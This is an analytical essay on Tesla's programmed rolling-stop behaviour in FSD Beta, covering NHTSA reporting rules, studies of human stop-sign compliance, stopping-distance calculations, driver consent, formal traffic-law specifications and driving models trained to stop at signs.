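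Outsiders may know little about crashes like the one in New Jersey in July 2025, when a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign and hit another car, killing its 82-year-old driver. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, found that Tesla had told NHTSA its driver-assistance system was engaged, which local news reports had not mentioned. Investigators have not established the cause. The software may have missed the sign, or the driver may have been using a simpler system or pressing the accelerator. There is no evidence that Tesla designed the car to run the stop sign.

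Tesla had to report that crash because a standing NHTSA order covers crashes in which a Level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. The order does not require a report when a car rolls through a stop sign without crashing. In a June 2026 letter, Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to extend the order to traffic violations and other incidents without a crash (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

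The agency is also considering violations by cars with no human driver. On 9 October 2026 it opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI RESUME* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, none of them a crash. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026). If it does, it will need a different argument from the one in PE25012, which depends on the car surprising its driver.

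Neither NHTSA nor Tesla appears to have changed its position on rolling stops. Basenor's *FSD vs. Rolling Stops* (August 2026), a post on a Tesla accessory seller's blog, states that the software still makes full stops. Some owners complain of a "double stop", in which the car stops at the line, creeps forward for a better view and stops again.

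## Evidence and arguments on deliberate rule-breaking by software

### Most human drivers roll too

Tesla's feature copied ordinary driving, since most American drivers don't come to a full stop at a stop sign when nobody else is at the intersection. In *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, Feest (1968) observed 391 drivers who met no cross traffic at three stop signs in Berkeley, California. Only 14 percent stopped fully, while 62 percent rolled through very slowly, 21 percent slowed a little, and 4 percent kept their speed. In a smaller group that met cross traffic, 78 percent stopped.

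Drivers in Feest's study treated the stop sign as a yield sign, and the police seldom objected. Of 22,158 citations for moving violations in Berkeley in 1966, 617 were for stop sign violations. Feest suggested that the "living law" arguably allowed the rolling stop that the written law prohibited.

Later counts had similar results. Liu's *Explore Driver Behavior at Rural High-Speed All-Way Stop Control Intersections* used speed and position data from instrumented cars around Ann Arbor, Michigan. Reporters for NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* filmed five intersections. *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022) used video from a study of drivers with diabetes.

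| Source | Observations | Full stop | Rolling stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feest | 391 drivers, three signs, no cross traffic | 14% | 62% |
| Liu | Trips through six rural all-way stops | Under 15% | Not given |
| NBC Connecticut | More than 2,300 vehicles, five intersections | 24% | 71% |
| *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* | 3,004 approaches to stop signs | 38% | 50% |

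Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study* reports that nearly half of drivers treated stop signs as yield signs. The group campaigns for cyclists, worked with a traffic-camera company and chose places where residents had raised safety concerns. These factors might have raised the figure, but it is lower than most of the others.

None of these counts closely matches the conditions of Tesla's feature. Liu's intersections were all-way stops, but on roads with speeds of at least 40 mph, where the feature would not have worked. *Evaluating Driver Braking and Stopping Behavior at Rural Intersections* (2018) uses "rolling" for minimum speeds above 0.5 mph and up to 5 mph, and classes anything faster as "no stop". By that definition, a Tesla at its permitted maximum of 5.6 mph would be classed as "no stop".

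Rolling through a stop sign may be unsafe even though most drivers do it. Researchers at Iowa State University studied 38 crashes, near-crashes and similar events at rural intersections and found that they were more likely to involve a driver who had not stopped. Drivers in these events were also more likely to be distracted, so the failure to stop may have been a result of distraction rather than the cause of the event. The study therefore provides little evidence about attentive drivers who roll through at walking pace.

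### What owners said when the car began to stop

*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) reports on Zoom interviews with 103 Tesla users about when and why they switched off Autopilot or FSD Beta. It sorts their answers into categories, one of which is rolling through stop signs.

One user said rolling was normal in some places and the compulsory stop made the drive "less natural". Another complained that the car now sat at stop signs for a long time and caused a "huge traffic delay", and said they used FSD Beta less as a result. An owner in California complained to NHTSA about the agency's decision. According to VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11467542*, other drivers honked at the car and passed it aggressively, and the owner now considered it unsafe.

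The annoyance is believable, since many drivers expect the car in front to roll, but the interviews can't show how common the annoyance was. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited through Tesla forums and social media, and their sample was 91 percent men and 30 percent engineers. They asked about switching the software off in general, so rolling stops came up only when a user raised them. They did not measure delays or near-misses, or include pedestrians or the drivers behind.

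Some of the delay may have come after the stop, as several users described the car creeping forward or hesitating when the way was clear. A full stop followed by a prompt departure might have bothered them less, and Tesla could improve the departure without breaking the law.

### How far the car travels before it stops

In the comments under his blog post, Templeton argued that a rolling stop would not cause a car to hit anyone, because from that speed "you can literally stop in 1.1 feet". The braking distance from speed v at a constant deceleration a is v²/2a. The feature's maximum speed of 5.6 mph is 2.5 m/s, so firm braking at 7 m/s² would stop the car in 6.25/14, or about 0.45 m (1.5 feet). Stopping in 1.1 feet would take about 9.3 m/s², close to the limit for ordinary tires on dry pavement. Templeton's figure is a little optimistic, but the car would stop almost immediately once the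 brakes were on.

The formula leaves out the time before anyone brakes. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 3.75 m first.

| Case | Travel before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software brakes with no delay, from 5.6 mph | 0 m | 0.45 m | 0.45 m |
| Driver brakes after 1.5 seconds, from 5.6 mph | 3.75 m | 0.45 m | 4.2 m |
| Driver brakes after 1.5 seconds, from 2 mph | 1.34 m | 0.06 m | 1.4 m |

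The last row uses Musk's figure for the usual speed of a roll. Templeton's case is much stronger at that speed, but Tesla's software allowed rolls at nearly three times that speed. The 1.5 seconds is for a driver who is watching the right spot and has realized, without any warning, that the car will not stop.

Koopman's objection concerns cases in which the software never brakes. He told Krisher that towns often put all-way stops where children cross without a crossing guard, and asked what would happen if the software classified a child as not "relevant". In an earlier interview with Streetsblog California, he had raised the possibility of someone stepping out from behind a bush. If the software fails to detect a child or classifies the child as irrelevant, the 0.45 m figure does not apply, and the child's safety depends on the driver, whose figure is 4.2 m.

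Templeton answered that a total failure of perception is dangerous everywhere, not only at stop signs. This is true, and a full stop would not fix it. A car pulling away at a moderate 1.5 m/s² is back at 2.5 m/s after about two meters, so it may cross the far side of a crosswalk as fast as one that rolled. But a full stop adds time for the cameras to capture more frames from a stationary viewpoint, for the driver to look again, and for a running child to come into view.

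That extra time matters more if the car's perception is unreliable near stop signs, as some of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees thought it was. One said the car had slowed for a stop sign and then kept going until the driver braked. Another said that in a test at 45 mph, the car ran a stop sign missing from its map and halted on the other side. These anecdotes describe errors, not deliberate rolls, but they are relevant because the rolling-stop feature relied on the same cameras.

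### What "no known crashes" can show

Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature, but how reassuring that is depends on how much the cars had used it. Krisher's figures for the growth of the test allow a rough estimate. If there were 2,000 cars from October 2020 to September 2021 and the number then rose steadily to 60,000, the fleet had accumulated about 12,000 car-years by the time of the recall, more than four-fifths of them in the last four months.

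Under a standard rule of thumb, an event not seen in n trials could still have a true rate as high as 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Here that limit is one crash per 4,000 car-years. The record to January 2022 is therefore consistent with up to 15 such crashes a year in a fleet of 60,000 cars. The estimate doesn't depend on how often each car rolled through stop signs, provided that behavior stayed about the same.

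Fifteen is an upper limit, and the real number may have been zero. The record also reflects both the software and its testers, whom Tesla had told to watch it closely and some of whom presumably braked when a roll looked wrong. A fair comparison would need the crash rate of the same cars making full stops, which nobody has published.

### One choice in a menu, many violations

Even if rolling stops were safe enough, it would still matter who decided to break the law. A commenter under Templeton's post quoted Koopman as writing that Tesla was "removing agency from the human driver in deciding when to break the law". In the quoted passage, Koopman objected that owners did not know what they were agreeing to, yet would be fully liable if the car hit a cyclist or a child. He wanted the driver to approve every violation.

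Templeton conceded that many users did not know the car could roll through stop signs. But he replied that they had agreed to test software that could do thousands of illegal and dangerous things, many of them far worse, and that "the rolling stop was just the only one that was deliberate."

That last point weakens his argument. Someone who agrees to supervise an imperfect system accepts that it will make mistakes, and can reasonably assume that the manufacturer is trying to fix them. Accepting mistakes doesn't imply agreeing to violations the manufacturer has chosen, and a line of text about following distance and rolling stops is weak evidence that an owner agreed to them.

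Tesla could technically have asked the driver to approve each rolling stop, because it already sold a similar feature. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025) describes trials in which Tesla's simpler stop-sign feature halted at the line and the driver gave permission to proceed. Asking before each rolling stop would have returned the decision to the person who would get the ticket, but it would have been pointless, since a driver who has to respond to a prompt saves no effort by not stopping. It would also have given no say to pedestrians, who bear some of the risk.

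In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) write that a human driver can weigh the chance of a fine against the time saved and decide on the spot whether to break a rule, whereas engineers must settle an automated vehicle's general rules of behavior when they build it. For vehicles that drive themselves, at Levels 4 and 5, they would place most of the liability on manufacturers and programmers. Tesla's engineers also settled FSD Beta's rolling-stop rule in advance, but the law still treated the driver as responsible.

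### Writing a rule and its exceptions in logic

To make a car obey traffic law, engineers have to turn the law's sentences into conditions that a computer can check. Many use temporal logic, which adds words like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary true-or-false statements. In *LawBreaker* (2022), Sun, Poskitt and colleagues built a language of this kind and wrote 24 Chinese traffic laws in it. They then searched for simulated situations in which Baidu's Apollo driving software would break these laws. Apollo violated 14 of the laws, and 173 of the test cases ended in accidents.

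A stop-sign rule in the style of their traffic-light rules could read:

always (stop sign within 2 m → speed below 0.5 km/h within 3 time steps)

The arrow means "if the first part is true, the second must be too". The numbers are a choice, because the law requires a "stop" and a sensor never reads exactly zero. With this threshold, a roll at 5.6 mph (9 km/h) or at Musk's 2 mph breaks the rule, but a roll at 0.1 mph, the bottom of Tesla's range, does not.

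An exception goes on the left of the arrow:

always (stop sign within 2 m AND NOT exception → speed below 0.5 km/h within 3 time steps)

If "exception" stands for Tesla's seven conditions, the rule places no requirement on the car when all seven hold. A checking program would then report a roll at 5.6 mph as correct behavior, even if the cameras had missed a cyclist. Sartor and colleagues state that their own system assumes accurate sensor readings, so Koopman's concern remains even if the logic is flawless.

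McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) point out in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* that laws for human drivers often use vague terms, such as reasonable care, that are hard to formalize. The requirement to stop at the line at a stop sign is about as clear as traffic law gets, so Tesla could hardly say that the rule was too vague to program.

### Exceptions that prevent harm and exceptions that save time

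Sometimes two rules conflict and a car must break one of them. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys several ways of handling this, including "rulebooks", which rank rules by importance. A car may cross a lane marking to avoid an obstacle because avoiding a collision ranks higher than staying in the lane. The software breaks the lower rule only as much as it must to follow the higher one.

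A rulebook that ranks driving rules by priority would produce Tesla's rolling stop only if someone ranked convenience above obeying the stop sign. Stopping at an empty intersection doesn't conflict with any safety rule, so the car can obey every rule with a delay of a few seconds. Rolling through mainly benefits the people in the car and those behind it.

Tesla did not design the rolling stop to prevent harm by matching the behavior of surrounding traffic, though owners who complained of honking and aggressive passing implied that it had this effect. Their argument is fair in principle, since a driver who expects the car ahead to roll might run into it if it stops. But none of the seven conditions for a roll depended on whether a car was close behind, and the requirement that no relevant moving cars be near the intersection could even have prevented a roll when there was a car behind. The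 function was meant for empty intersections, where a full stop would not have bothered other drivers.

It also matters who writes the exception. In the simulation by Sartor and colleagues, a monitor records any vehicle that enters on a red light as a potential violation, and a second program checks whether the law excuses it. The program labels an ambulance's violation "mitigated" and an ordinary car's "punishable". The ambulance's exemption comes from public rules and holds only if crossing doesn't directly cause an accident. A Tesla rolling past a stop sign would be punishable under this scheme, however carefully its engineers had chosen the conditions, because Tesla wrote its own exemption.

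Some US state legislatures have relaxed the rule for cyclists, letting them treat stop signs as yield signs. Hammon (2024) reports in *Research* that an Oregon State University study found these laws led neither riders nor motorists to act unsafely. The result doesn't carry over to cars, which are far heavier and do much more damage at the same speed, but it does suggest that a full stop isn't always essential to safety.

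Templeton similarly noted that the Netherlands and other countries use yield signs and roundabouts where Americans would put stop signs, and have better safety records. That is a good argument for replacing some American stop signs but a weaker one for ignoring the rest, because pedestrians at a stop sign have reason to expect cars to stop. Koopman compared a 5.6 mph roll to treating the stop sign as a yield sign. Rolling through is legal where the road authority has posted a yield sign, which everyone can see.

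### Rolling stops that nobody programs

Tesla's engineers explicitly programmed the 2020 rolling-stop feature. Developers can also train a neural network to imitate recordings of human driving. Since most people roll through stop signs, a network that imitates them well could learn to do the same without anyone asking for it.

An experiment in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how hard it is to teach driving software to stop at stop signs. It tested two publicly available driving models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, which plan a path from camera images and a navigation command. At reconstructed intersections where only the model's road had a stop sign, AutoVLA planned a proper stop before the line in 10 percent of tests, and ReCogDrive never did.

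The researchers then trained both models on demonstrations from a simple rule-based driver, which aimed to stop half a meter before the line and waited two seconds if there was no cross traffic. After four rounds, AutoVLA stopped in 90 percent of tests and ReCogDrive in 67 percent.

The low starting scores don't prove that the models had learned to roll through stop signs from people. Luo and colleagues had added stop signs to some scenes that originally had none, so the drivers in those recordings had no reason to stop. The models may also have seen too few examples. The remaining failures are more informative because they persisted after training aimed at this behavior. ReCogDrive also got better at stopping but not at giving way to cross traffic, which is the purpose of the rule. It gave way in 59 percent of tests both before and after the training.

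Tesla could switch off the rolling stop because it was a hand-written function, but a habit that a network has learned from human drivers can't be switched off that way. Developers could remove recordings of drivers who roll through stop signs, but they would lose about 60 to 85 percent of their stop-sign examples, judging by the counts in Berkeley, Connecticut and the diabetes study. They could also add demonstrations of full stops, as Luo and colleagues did, or write a rule that overrides the network and forces a stop.

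If a company knows that people roll through stop signs and trains its network on unaltered recordings of their driving, it has also made a decision. That decision would be harder for outsiders to detect. NHTSA could read Tesla's seven conditions for a rolling stop because engineers had written them down. A company whose network had learned rolling stops from recordings would first have to run tests to find out when its own cars made them.
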